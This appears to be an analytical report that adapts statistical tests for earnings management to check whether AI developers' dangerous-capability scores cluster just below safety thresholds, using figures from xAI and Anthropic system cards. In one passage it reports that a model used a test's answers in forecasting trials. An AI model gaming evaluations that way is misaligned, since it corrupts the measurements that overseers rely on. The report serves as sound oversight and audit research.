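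Developers of large AI models rarely publish enough for this check. xAI reports that Grok 4.1's filter for restricted biology requests missed 3% of the requests it should have blocked. It doesn't report the number of requests or the share of harmless ones that the filter blocked, so outsiders can't cross-check the figure. If a developer published all three scores and the two totals, outsiders could check them in seconds.

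Internal checks also miss real numbers reported in the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. A system card with the same error could pass every arithmetic check, so an investigator should also compare the card with earlier ones.

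### Comparing xAI's cards

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. xAI's November 2025 card for Grok 4.1 gives the older Grok 4 a score of 0.60 on it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, gives Grok 4 a score of 0.55 on the same test and does not mention the change.

Eight other dangerous-capability scores for Grok 4 appear in both cards, and all eight match to two decimal places, so xAI probably didn't repeat the whole set of tests or switch to another snapshot of Grok 4 throughout. The original card also lists a score of 0.71 for the version of Grok 4 on xAI's website, but mixing up the two versions would have raised the number.

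xAI may have changed the set of questions. In its two 2025 cards it says that it used only the questions without images, and it omits that statement from the April card. If a fraction f of the full test has images, Grok 4 would need a score on those questions of

0.60 − 0.05/f

to bring its overall score down to 0.55. That works out at 0.50 if half the questions have images and 0.45 if a third do. Both are believable for a model that scored only 0.29 on FigQA, a test of reading scientific figures. One result fits less well. Grok 4.20 scored 0.66 on FigQA, so it should have gained from the image questions, yet its virology score was 0.54, slightly below Grok 4's. Its performance on the text questions may have dropped, or the change may have had another cause.

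A stricter grading rule could also lower the score without any change in the model's answers. *The Metanym Game* re-marked three models' GPQA answers, accepting only explicit final answers, and the scores fell by 1.5 to 3.5 points. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) recommends that developers state their grading rule, report how often it affects an answer, and publish more than one number. Chance could also explain the lower score if xAI re-ran only this test.

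A change to the full question set seems the most likely explanation, perhaps to compare Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 on the same questions. The direction of the revision also gives little reason to suspect concealment, because it removes most of the apparent fall in dangerous capability from the old figure of 0.60 to the new model's 0.54. The comparison with Grok 4.1 is more likely to mislead. xAI reported 0.61 for that model in November on text questions alone, so the apparent decline to Grok 4.20's 0.54 could come entirely from the choice of questions. xAI could settle whether it does by publishing both models' scores on each set.

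xAI did announce a correction to another test. In the original Grok 4 card it described a set of thousands of harmful requests in six languages and reported that the version for business customers answered 0.00 of them. In November it disclosed that an error in the settings had limited the tests in earlier cards to the English requests. On the full set, Grok 4.1 answered 0.07 with extended reasoning and 0.05 without it. xAI warned that the new results were not directly comparable with the old ones, and it gave no corrected figure for Grok 4, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from the other languages. No arithmetic check could have found this error, because 0.00 is a possible score on any number of requests. The disclosure counts in xAI's favour, even though the original claim had stood for about three months.

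Comparing a card's text with its tables can also reveal mistakes. In the April card, xAI writes that Grok 4.20 performs worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a test about genetic cloning experiments, but the card's table lists 0.67 for the model and 0.60 for humans. Almost the same sentence appears in the November card, where it was true because Grok 4.1 had scored 0.46. Someone probably reused the old text without checking it against the new results. The April sentence understates a dangerous capability, and the investigator should record the score from the table and note the contradiction.

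## Testing for scores clustered just below a threshold

A developer that runs a test five times and publishes the lowest score will pass every arithmetic check, because the score is genuine. If developers often did this when a result fell close to a limit, it would show up only across many reports, as scores bunched just below the limit. Most tests for bunching come from accounting, where researchers have applied them to company profits and debated the results for almost thirty years. Companies want their profits to land above a threshold, but the statistics work the same way in both directions.

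### The gap in company earnings

Managers have some freedom over the profit their company reports. They can put off maintenance, cut prices to bring sales forward, or make optimistic guesses about which customers will pay. Accountants call this earnings management, and much of it is legal. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, looked for it in the distribution of profits across many companies. They divided each company's annual earnings by its stock-market value at the start of the year and counted how many companies fell into each narrow interval, or bin. If managers were indifferent between a small loss and a small profit, the counts should change smoothly from one bin to the next. Instead, there were unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. Changes in earnings followed the same pattern, with unusually few small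 decreases and unusually many small increases.

*The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity* (Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2022) gives yearly figures for US companies with sales above $2 million, grouping earnings into bins half a percent of market value wide. In 1991, the bin just below zero had 68% fewer companies than a smooth curve would predict, and the bin just above zero had 60% more.

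*Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) studied the quarterly earnings per share of 5,387 US companies between 1974 and 1996, grouped into one-cent bins. Its statistic, τ, compares the distribution at a threshold with the distribution predicted from the surrounding bins, and values above 2 are good evidence of a jump. τ was 6.61 at the threshold of matching the company's earnings from the same quarter a year earlier, 5.63 at the average forecast by stock analysts, and 4.36 at a profit of one cent per share.

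The size of τ does not show which threshold managers care about most, so Degeorge and his co-authors tested each threshold separately among companies that had met or missed each of the others. The jump at one cent of profit appeared in every group, while the jump at the analysts' forecast appeared only among companies that had met the other threshold in the comparison. They concluded that making a profit matters most to managers, even though that threshold had the lowest τ.

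They also tested whether companies that barely reach a target do worse the following year, which would be expected if managers borrow from next year's profit to reach this year's target. Among companies that finished the year with a good quarter, those that matched the previous year's earnings or beat them by up to 4 cents a share had a median increase of 8 cents the next year. Those that had missed by 1 to 5 cents had a median increase of 13 cents, which fits the borrowing explanation. However, companies that had beaten the previous year by 5 to 9 cents should also have improved more than those that barely reached the target, and their median increase was only 9 cents.

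### The standardised-difference test

Burgstahler and Dichev's test compares the count in one bin with the average of its two neighbours. If nᵢ is the count in the bin of interest, the statistic is

z = [nᵢ − (nᵢ₋₁ + nᵢ₊₁)/2] / √V,

with the variance

V = Np(1 − p) + (N/4)q(1 − q).

N is the total number of results, p is the share of them in the bin, and q is the combined share in the two neighbouring bins.

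Suppose an investigator has 100 results, each with an upper limit that the reporter wants to stay under. The bin just below the limit holds 18 results, the next bin down holds 10, and the bin just above the limit holds 6. The two neighbouring bins average 8, so the excess is 10. The variance of the excess is 14.76 + 3.36 = 18.12, so its standard error is 4.26 and z is 10 / 4.26 = 2.35. If the true distribution were a straight line across these bins, chance would produce a z at least that high about 1% of the time.

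If every count were halved, the pattern would be the same but z would fall to 1.66, and chance would produce a value at least that large about 5% of the time. For a given pattern, z grows with the square root of the number of results, so it measures the strength of the evidence, not the extent of the manipulation.

The variance formula also omits a third term, Npq, which *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation* (Lahr, 2014) includes. The term is needed because a result that falls in one bin cannot also fall in its neighbour. Adding it lowers z from 2.35 to 2.18 in the full example and from 1.66 to 1.54 in the halved one. The halved example is then no longer significant at the usual 5% level, so anyone with a small dataset should use the full formula.

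Manipulation also distorts the comparison, because it moves results from the bin just above the limit to the one just below. Each result that crosses adds one to the lower bin and reduces the neighbours' average by 0.5, so the excess rises by 1.5. Seven crossings would turn a smooth sequence of 10, 11 and 13 into the 10, 18 and 6 of the example. The excess of 10 therefore overstates the number of results that moved. The larger excess makes the test more sensitive, but an investigator should not quote it as a count of manipulated reports.

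The test can raise a false alarm when the limit lies near the peak of the distribution, because a bin at the peak naturally holds more results than its neighbours. For 100 honestly reported results from a bell curve, in bins one standard deviation wide, a bin centred on the peak has an expected count of about 38, and its neighbours about 24 each. These counts give a z of 2.0 even with the full variance formula. Halving the bin width reduces z to 0.4.

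Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) explain in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* that the bin width should roughly match the distance that a reporter can move a result. Much wider bins include many results too far from the limit for anyone to have moved, while much narrower bins spread the gap and the excess so thinly that no single bin stands out.

### Density tests

McCrary (2008) designed a test that depends much less on the choice of bins. Economists often compare people just above and just below a cutoff, such as an income limit for a benefit, and the comparison fails if people can adjust their income to qualify. McCrary's test fits a separate smooth line to the distribution on each side of the cutoff, using only results within a chosen distance h, called the bandwidth. It then compares the heights of the two lines at the cutoff, f₊ above and f₋ below:

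θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋,

with a standard error of approximately

√[(24/5)(1/f₊ + 1/f₋)/(Nh)].

A θ of zero means the two lines meet. If each side has about 30 results within one bandwidth, the standard error is about 0.57, and one line would have to be about three times as high as the other for the difference to be significant. A peak near the cutoff causes less trouble here than in the standardised-difference test, because the lines can slope in different directions. However, the test detects only net movement, so adjustments could cancel out if some reporters wanted to be above the cutoff and others below it.

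McCrary's method first sorts results into very fine bins. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2020) avoid binning by fitting curves to the cumulative distribution (the share of results at or below each value). Their method also sets the bandwidth from the data, so the investigator has fewer chances to pick settings that produce a striking answer.

Lahr chooses the bandwidth by resampling. The procedure draws many new samples from the observed results to estimate how much the distribution could vary by chance, adjusts the smooth curve until it stays within that range, and then tests for a jump. When Lahr applied this to US companies from 1976 to 2010, many earlier findings became much weaker. The jump at zero earnings remained, but the one at analysts' forecasts disappeared.

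Lahr attributes the forecast result to rounding. Companies and analysts usually round earnings per share to the cent, so many forecast errors are exactly zero, and a smooth curve cannot fit that spike. Degeorge and colleagues had warned that dividing rounded earnings by the share price also creates a false pile-up at the threshold, because every zero stays at zero while the other values scatter. Investigators should therefore check how the figures were rounded before testing for bunching, especially if the threshold is itself a round number.

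A smooth curve for the whole dataset may also be the wrong comparison if the dataset mixes different kinds of reporter. *Modeling the Determinants of Meet-or-Just-Beat Behavior in Distribution Discontinuity Tests* (Byzalov and Basu, 2019) presents a test in which the expected distribution can depend on several explanatory variables. An investigator could use it to account for the size of each company.

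### Estimating how many results moved

Unlike these tests, bunching estimators directly estimate how many results crossed the limit. Economists who study taxes developed them. An investigator fits a smooth curve to the results far from the limit, extends it across the range near the limit, and compares it with the actual counts there. If the curve in the earlier example predicted 11 results just below the limit and 13 just above, the actual counts of 18 and 6 would mean a surplus of 7 below and a shortage of 7 above. The two should match if reporters only moved results across the limit. A shortage with no surplus would suggest that they had left results out.

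Gibbs, Simcoe and Waguespack (2022), in *Does Earnings Management Matter for Strategy Research?*, applied the method to US companies' return on assets (profit divided by total assets) between 1992 and 2018. They sorted the returns into 200 bins and fitted a polynomial to those outside the suspect zone. They tried many combinations of curve and zone by computer, rejected any in which the surplus just above zero differed significantly from the shortage just below it, and kept the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. They estimated that about 15% of all yearly results had been moved from a loss to a profit.

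That figure could include companies whose managers worked harder to avoid a loss. Gibbs and his co-authors therefore repeated the analysis with operating cash flow, which depends less on accounting judgements, and found that only about 4% of results had moved. They concluded that accounting choices explain most of the shift in profits. The comparison is useful, but both percentages depend on how well the polynomial estimates the honest distribution inside a zone where, by assumption, nobody can observe it. The shape of the fitted curve affects the estimates more when the zone is wider.

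### The caliper test

Gerber and Malhotra (2008) introduced a simpler test for published research, called the caliper test. A result usually counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z-statistic above 1.96, and significant results are easier to publish. The caliper test counts the results in two equally narrow bands, one on each side of the cutoff. If nobody favoured one side, each of these results would be about equally likely to fall on either.

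In the running example, 18 results are just below the limit and 6 are just above. If each result were equally likely to fall on either side, 18 or more would fall below the limit about 1.1% of the time. For a split of 9 and 3, the figure is 7.3%. Equal chances are a reasonable assumption only if the bands are narrow enough that the distribution of honest results is nearly flat across them. If 60% of honest results in these bands would fall below the limit, chance would produce 18 or more out of 24 almost 10% of the time, and the evidence would no longer be convincing.

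Gerber and Malhotra applied the test to two leading political science journals and found so many results just past the cutoff that the probability of such an imbalance arising by chance was about 1 in 32 billion. But the imbalance does not show whether researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that passed, or whether journals rejected papers that narrowly missed.

Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these explanations using 50,000 tests from three economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. The surplus was 10% to 20% of the barely significant results. They argued that journals' preference for significant results could not produce this pattern by itself, so researchers must have chosen among analyses. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) then applied caliper tests and other methods to more than 21,000 results from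 25 economics journals. They found more bunching in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique with many optional choices, than in randomised experiments. This supports the idea that bunching grows with the reporter's freedom to choose.

### The dispute over what the earnings gap means

Durtschi and Easton (2005, 2009) argued that researchers' own methods had created the gap in company earnings. Researchers divide earnings by market value or share price to compare large and small companies, but investors tend to put a lower price on companies that make losses. If one company earns 1 cent a share at a share price of $10, and another loses 1 cent a share at a price of $1.50, their scaled earnings are 0.1% and −0.67%. In bins half a percent wide, the profit falls in the first bin above zero but the loss falls in the second bin below it, so a gap could appear just below zero even if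 no company had adjusted its earnings. Durtschi and Easton also blamed sample selection, which could have the same effect if the databases more often lack prices for companies with small losses.

Beaver, McNichols and Nelson (2007) pointed to taxes and special items (unusual gains or charges, such as the cost of closing a factory). If a company has a pre-tax profit of 0.6% of its market value and pays 35% tax, it reports a profit of 0.39%, which falls in the first profit bin. A company with an equally large loss may get no matching tax relief and stay at −0.6%, outside the first loss bin. Large special charges push other loss-making companies further from zero.

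Durtschi and Easton showed that the gap went away without scaling, but they used equal-width bins for companies of very different sizes. Burgstahler and Chuk replied that a gap can vanish because the test has become too weak to detect it. In their data for 1990 to 2009, the median market value was $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of companies and about $2 billion in the largest. A bin $100,000 wide, for example, would cover 1.3% of market value at the smaller median and 0.005% at the larger. Most of the results near zero would also come from the smallest companies.

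When Burgstahler and Chuk left earnings unscaled but used wider bins for larger companies, they found significant gaps in the three larger size quartiles and inconclusive evidence in the smallest. This is strong evidence against the claim that scaling creates the gap, but a weaker answer to Beaver and his co-authors, because the unscaled figures still include taxes and special items. Burgstahler and Chuk also cite studies that found gaps in earnings measures that managers had a reason to adjust, but not in closely related measures that they had little reason to adjust. Scaling and selection would affect both kinds of measure equally, so these comparisons bear directly on whether either one causes the gaps.

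Other evidence is harder to reconcile with earnings management. In *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003) looked for it in accruals, the items that make reported profit differ from cash flow, such as sales that customers haven't yet paid for. They estimated the part of each company's accruals that its sales, equipment and growth did not explain, and treated it as discretionary. If managers had used accruals to turn small losses into small profits, companies with small profits should have had more discretionary accruals than companies with small losses, but both groups had similarly high levels. The gap just below zero also remained when the researchers looked only at companies whose discretionary accruals had lowered their profit.

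The method may have missed the adjustments. Even the best version explained only about 20% of the variation in accruals on average, although it tended to flag companies that US regulators had accused of inflating profits. Managers could also have reached a profit by cutting costs or selling more. Dechow and colleagues suggest that stock exchanges may have preferred profitable companies and so kept some loss-making ones out of the data, which could explain the missing losses even if nobody changed a number.

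### How the gap changed after 2002

Gilliam and colleagues (2015) found that the gap disappeared around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US rules on audits and company accounts. They found no change in scaling, selection or taxes that could explain this, so the timing seemed to support earnings management as the cause of the gap.

Chardonnens and colleagues noticed that the stock market had also changed. During the dotcom boom of the late 1990s, many companies with almost no revenue sold shares to the public at very high prices. A company that lost $4 million and had a market value of $1 billion would have scaled earnings of −0.4%, which falls in the first loss bin. Such companies filled the gap without any change in how other companies reported. After removing companies with sales below $2 million, the researchers found a gradual decline that began in the 1990s.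 The table shows some of their yearly results for the remaining companies.

| Year | Companies | Small losses compared with expected, 0.5% bin | z, 0.5% bin | Small losses compared with expected, 1.5% bin | z, 1.5% bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 4,034 | −68% | −5.61 | −47% | −11.67 |
| 1997 | 5,932 | −39% | −4.49 | −33% | −10.18 |
| 2002 | 4,921 | −41% | −3.18 | −23% | −5.73 |
| 2003 | 4,605 | −19% | −2.21 | +1% | 0.79 |
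| 2010 | 3,615 | −41% | −3.02 | −8% | −1.78 |
| 2019 | 3,124 | +29% | 2.87 | −5% | −1.15 |

The results depend on the bin width. With the wide bin and the dotcom companies excluded, the shortage of small losses seems to have declined slowly, from an average of 13% in 1999–2001 to 10% in 2004–2006. It seems to vanish if only 2002 and 2003 are compared, with or without those companies, but 2002 was an unusual year. With the narrow bin, the shortage returned in 2010, and 2019 had a significant surplus of small losses that no obvious incentive explains. Someone who examined only one year and one bin width could have found a shortage, a surplus or neither.

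Chardonnens and his co-authors could not establish what caused the decline, but they suggest that changes to the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules may explain it. Before 1995, a company needed profits to be sure of staying on the exchange, and later rules gave profits much less weight. This explanation fits both sides of the dispute. Managers may have stopped adjusting profits once a small loss no longer threatened the listing, or the exchange may have stopped excluding companies with small losses.

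*Kinked accounting?* (2024) found that the gap in Europe did not disappear after the European Union introduced comparable audit rules in 2006. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) found that the gap in US quarterly earnings also persisted after Sarbanes-Oxley and shrank less than the annual one. This is consistent with auditors limiting earnings management, because US companies must have their annual accounts audited but not their quarterly ones. The study also reports that the standardised difference was about twice as large for quarterly earnings. That comparison reveals little, because the study had 829,664 quarterly results and 222,611 annual ones, and a sample nearly four times as large would by itself roughly double the statistic.

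*The Upside of Loss Aversion* (Neel, 2025) compared 49 countries and found a significant gap only in those where people are more averse to losses. This supports the idea that the gap depends on how investors react to a loss, but it does not show how companies avoid reporting one.

### When bunching is good evidence of manipulation

Bunching is most informative when reporters knew the limit in advance, had a reason to stay on one side of it, and could adjust their results by about the right amount. When Degeorge and colleagues simulated managers who knew their true earnings exactly, the bin just below the target emptied completely. When the managers were unsure of their earnings, some missed the target anyway and others aimed higher to be safe, so the gap partly filled in and the peak moved slightly past the target. A lack of sharp bunching is therefore weak evidence of honesty if reporters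 cannot predict their results well.

Nothing except reporters' adjustments should distort the counts at the limit. Taxes and listing rules complicated the earnings research because they treat profits and losses differently, and rounding complicated it by piling up values at exactly zero. An investigator can look for such problems by running the same test where no limit exists, and on similar results that reporters had no reason to adjust. If bunching appears there too, the method or the data probably caused it. A limit that moves allows an even better check, because the natural shape of the distribution can't easily explain bunching that moves with the limit.

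The investigator should choose the bins or bandwidth before looking at the results, then report whether other reasonable choices give the same answer. The surplus of scores on one side of the limit should also roughly match the shortage on the other, because a shortage alone could come from withheld results. The most direct way to confirm false reporting is to measure the same thing again. Researchers did this with factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat and confirmed that auditors had filed false reports.

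Even convincing evidence of bunching does not show which results were manipulated. In the running example, about 11 of the 18 results just below the limit would have been there without manipulation, so accusing all 18 reporters would be wrong in most cases.

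## What clustering tests can find in AI reports

Nobody seems to have published a bunching study of dangerous-capability scores. A study of company earnings can compare thousands of profits with a single threshold of zero, but AI developers use many tests, each with its own scale and threshold. An investigator therefore has to put the results on a common scale before counting them.

### Converting scores to distances

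For a test on which a high score signals danger, the distance below the limit is

d = (T − s)/SE,

where T is the limit, s is the reported score and SE is its standard error. If a low number signals danger, such as the number of serious mistakes in a weapons plan, the investigator reverses the sign. A score of 45% against a limit of 50% has a distance of 1 on a test of 100 questions and 3.2 on a test of 1,000.

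The investigator can then pool the distances and apply the caliper test. With a band one standard error wide on each side, this means counting the results with d between 0 and 1 and those with d between −1 and 0.

Scaling can distort this comparison, as it may have done in the earnings research. The standard error of a percentage shrinks as the score moves away from 50%. On a 100-question test with a limit of 80%, a score of 75% is 1.2 standard errors below the limit, while a score of 85% is 1.4 above it. Equal gaps look smaller below the limit, so more of the low results fall inside the band. One remedy is to scale every result on a test by the standard error of a score at the limit, √(T(1 − T)/n).

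### Thirteen usable results

Most of Anthropic's numerical limits are for what it calls "rule-out" tests. A score below the limit helps rule out a dangerous capability, and a score above it means only that the test can no longer do so. A few tests also have a higher "rule-in" limit, and a score above that limit counts as evidence of the capability. Under the rules in force until early 2026, the company's leaders made the final decision after weighing all the evidence.

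Seven Anthropic models released between May 2025 and early February 2026 yield 13 results with a numerical limit and enough detail to estimate a standard error. They come from four tests:

- **SWE-bench hard subset:** the model fixes real software bugs that would take an engineer more than an hour.
- **Weapons planning:** hired participants draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the score is the ratio between the marks of those with and without the model.
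- **Weapons knowledge:** the score is the number of questions on which the model does better than experts.
- **Deduplication:** the model writes a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, and the score is the share of attempts that are accurate enough.

| Model | Test | Score | Limit | Standard errors below limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | SWE-bench hard subset | 16.6 of 42 | 21 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
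| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench hard subset | 15.4 of 42 | 21 | 1.8 to 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench hard subset | 18.4 of 42 | 21 | 0.8 to 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench hard subset | 20.4 of 45 | 22.5 | 0.6 to 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SWE-bench hard subset | 16.45 of 45 | 22.5 | 1.9 to 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench hard subset | 21 of 45 | 22.5 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench hard subset | 21.24 of 45 | 22.5 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
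| Claude Opus 4 | Weapons planning | 2.53× | 2.8× | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Weapons planning | 1.70× | 2.8× | 1.1 to 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Weapons knowledge | 17 of 33 | 27 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Weapons knowledge | 17 of 33 | 27 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Deduplication | 15 of 46 | 20% | −1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Deduplication | 8 of 29 | 20% | −0.9 |

For SWE-bench, the smaller distance accounts for chance in which problems were chosen. The larger distance includes only the variation between runs on the same problems and assumes ten runs. For the planning trial, Anthropic reports the groups' average scores with margins such as ±13% but doesn't define the margins, so the range covers their possible meanings.

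Using the smaller distances, five results lie within one standard error below a limit and one lies within one standard error above. If honest results were equally likely to fall on either side, at least five of six would fall below about 11% of the time. This probability depends heavily on how the standard errors are calculated. If they are calculated at the limit, Sonnet 4's deduplication result falls just outside one standard error, which leaves five results below and none above, and the probability drops to 3%. If the investigator counts only run-to-run variation on SWE-bench, one result remains on each side. This last version is the best check for a developer that reruns a test and picks the lowest score, because a developer rerunning the same problems can't benefit from luck in the choice of problems.

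Four of the five results just below a limit come from the same test. If those four are counted as one observation, there are two just below a limit and one just above, which is no evidence of bunching.

All 13 results in the table come from Anthropic, so the table can't show whether Anthropic's scores are more or less biased than other developers'. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported many of their 2025 biology scores without stating what score would signal danger. xAI reported 0.49 against a limit of 0.5, but on a test of dishonesty, not biology. Other developers' 2026 cards may add rows to the table.

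### The 50% limit on SWE-bench

Scores on the hard problems rose with each successive model, from 39.5% for Claude Opus 4 to 43.8% for Opus 4.1, 45.3% for Sonnet 4.5, 46.7% (21 of 45) for Opus 4.5 and 47.2% for Opus 4.6. The gains shrank as the scores approached 50%, as an investigator would expect if the developer were holding scores down.

However, Anthropic had little to gain from Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 scoring below this limit. The test belonged to a checkpoint for models that can do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. By the time a model reached the checkpoint, the company aimed to meet, or nearly meet, its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against theft of the model. When the best score was still 45.3%, Anthropic wrote in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that its models were arguably already at the checkpoint and that it had met the standard.

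The slowdown may also come from the problems themselves. If some of them have ambiguous instructions or faulty automated tests, even a much better model would keep failing them, and scores would level off.

The published averages don't fit the rule for this limit, which specifies an average over ten runs. Such an average can have only one decimal place, so it can't be Opus 4.6's 21.24 or Haiku 4.5's 16.45. Anthropic says in the Opus 4.6 card that it runs 30 trials of every evaluation in this area. Thirty full runs wouldn't give either average, but 29 would give both, so a single failed run could explain each one. Both scores are far enough from the 22.5 limit that the number of runs doesn't change which side they fall on.

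### Close results without a standard error

The first table omits several of the closest results because Anthropic gave too little detail to estimate their standard errors. The next table shows two tests that Anthropic repeated across many models. Research suite 2 consists of small AI research projects, and virology task 1 is the first of the two long virology tasks described earlier.

| Model | Research suite 2 (limit 0.60) | Virology task 1 (limit 0.80) |
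|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.355 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.365 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.507 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.514 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not reported | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.604 | 0.845 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.6124 | 0.79 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not reported | 0.81 |

The research suite is a useful comparison with SWE-bench because crossing its limit had greater consequences for Anthropic. A score below 0.60 helped the company show that a model could not replace an entry-level researcher. If a model could, Anthropic had promised to publish a case explaining how it would control the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, just over the limit. The score is a weighted average, and Anthropic chose the weights using its own judgement of each task's quality and relevance, so it could probably have kept the score under 0.60 if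 it had been determined to. Opus 4.5 crossed this limit but stayed below the less important one on SWE-bench, which is the opposite of what simple bias would predict.

Two other results deserve more suspicion. In a trial with Opus 4.5, people with PhD-level expertise wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and those who used the model scored 1.97 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. If the trial was about as precise as the earlier planning trial, the standard error was at least 0.37, so the result was less than a tenth of a standard error below 2 and chance could easily have put it on either side. The plans averaged 5.8 critical failures, so they did not meet the second warning sign Anthropic had registered, an average below 4.5.

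The other is Haiku 4.5's 0.76 on virology task 1. Anthropic released this model with its less strict ASL-2 safeguards, and a score above 0.80 could have made that decision harder to defend. The reporting rule was also slightly more favourable to the company than usual. For the biology tests on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported the highest score that any snapshot achieved on each test. According to the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, all of Haiku's scores came from the snapshot that did best on most tests, so another snapshot could have scored higher on this one. But Haiku scored only 0.17 on the second virology task, compared with 0.58 for Sonnet 4, which also had ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic discussed the high score openly and argued that the low one showed the model was not reliably good at designing genetic sequences. That argument is reasonable, but re-testing the first task would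 be more informative than any statistical analysis of the published score.

Six results were close to the limit in cases where crossing it could still have mattered. Opus 4's planning trial, Opus 4.5's virus trial and Haiku's virology score were below the limit, while the two highest research suite scores and Sonnet 4's deduplication score were above it. Closeness is judged by eye here because most of these results lack standard errors, but they show no tendency to fall below the limit.

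### Why honest scores collect below limits

Unlike company profits, which go up and down, AI scores mostly rise from one model to the next, so they approach a limit from below. Developers also tend to drop a test after a model passes it. After both Claude 4 models had passed the deduplication test, Anthropic declared it invalid for ruling out danger and left it out of the Sonnet 4.5 card. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic omitted biology tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated and said it would probably discontinue most of its automated AI research tests. Dropping such tests is reasonable, because a test that every new model passes can't rule anything out, but it also removes results that would have appeared above the limit.

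A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each new AI model raises the score by δ, the developer drops the test once a score crosses the limit, and the investigator counts results within h of the limit on either side. If h is at least δ, an average of h/δ results will fall below the limit and one will fall above it. When h is twice δ, two-thirds of honest results fall below, and the chance of finding at least five of six there is 35%, compared with 11% under an even split. The two sides balance only if h is no larger than δ. On SWE-bench, the last three gains were between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, while one standard error, allowing for the choice of problems, was about 7.4 points. A band one standard error wide on each side would cover several models, so far more honest results would fall below the limit than above it.

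Selective release can also remove results above a limit from the public record. If a developer must hold back any model that crosses the limit, the public never sees a system card with such a result. The effect should be weaker at Anthropic, because crossing a threshold has usually led to stricter safeguards instead of a cancelled release. Anthropic also published a full card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the general public. It said it restricted the model because of its hacking skills, and that its safety framework had not required this.

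Uneven checking is another cause. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a forecasting problem, two trials crossed the limit. Anthropic reviewed the records, found that the model had used the test's answers in both, and rightly ruled them invalid. However, if a developer looks hardest at results that cross a limit, it will catch more of the errors that raise scores than the errors that lower them. A broken tool or a badly written prompt that lowers a score may go unnoticed.

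Mistakes in a test's set-up can also affect several models at once. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored lower on research suite 2 than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. An investigator who treated the two low scores as independent evidence might count one mistake twice. Investigators should therefore group results from the same test or the same family of models, which reduces the 13 usable rows to about four groups, one for each test.

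### Crossings that developers announced

The strongest evidence against simple bias is that developers have reported crossing limits and have sometimes acted as though they had crossed one when the score was still below it. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 in the planning trial was under the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. Anthropic could have cited this result to justify weaker safeguards, but it decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger and released the model with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

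Anthropic was also open about its later models. It reported that Opus 4.6 was its first model to pass the lower limits on all six tasks in a computational biology set, and that its case that the model could not replace a junior researcher was weaker than for any earlier model. It decided as a precaution to publish the kind of risk report that would have been required if the model had crossed the capability threshold. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

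Other companies have made similar announcements. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology without definitive evidence, which put extra safeguards on a flagship product. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks, which it sets below the critical level as an early warning, but concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

These announcements make a consistent policy of hiding crossings unlikely, but they don't rule out bias in particular cases. Cases where the next step would be expensive are more revealing. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as in a "gray zone" for replacing junior researchers but still concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. It based that conclusion mainly on a survey of its own staff, which tests for bunching can't check.

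### When judgement replaces numbers

For the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether three months of work on the tools around the model would probably make it a full replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the last five because some of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. It concluded that each had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or was more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 out of 16. The follow-up may have cleared up real misunderstandings, and Anthropic disclosed it. But the company described no similar follow-up with the 11 who had given the reassuring answer, so the exercise could only lower the number who thought the model could replace a researcher. The survey also had no threshold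 set in advance for results to cluster around.

Anthropic moved further in this direction when it adopted version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026. Earlier versions required it to decide whether each model needed the safeguards of a particular safety level, and its cards compared scores with rule-out and rule-in limits. The new version still has thresholds but puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. In the Mythos Preview card, the first under the new version, the company acknowledged that its judgements of what models can do depend increasingly on subjective evidence, because the models had saturated many of its most objective tests.

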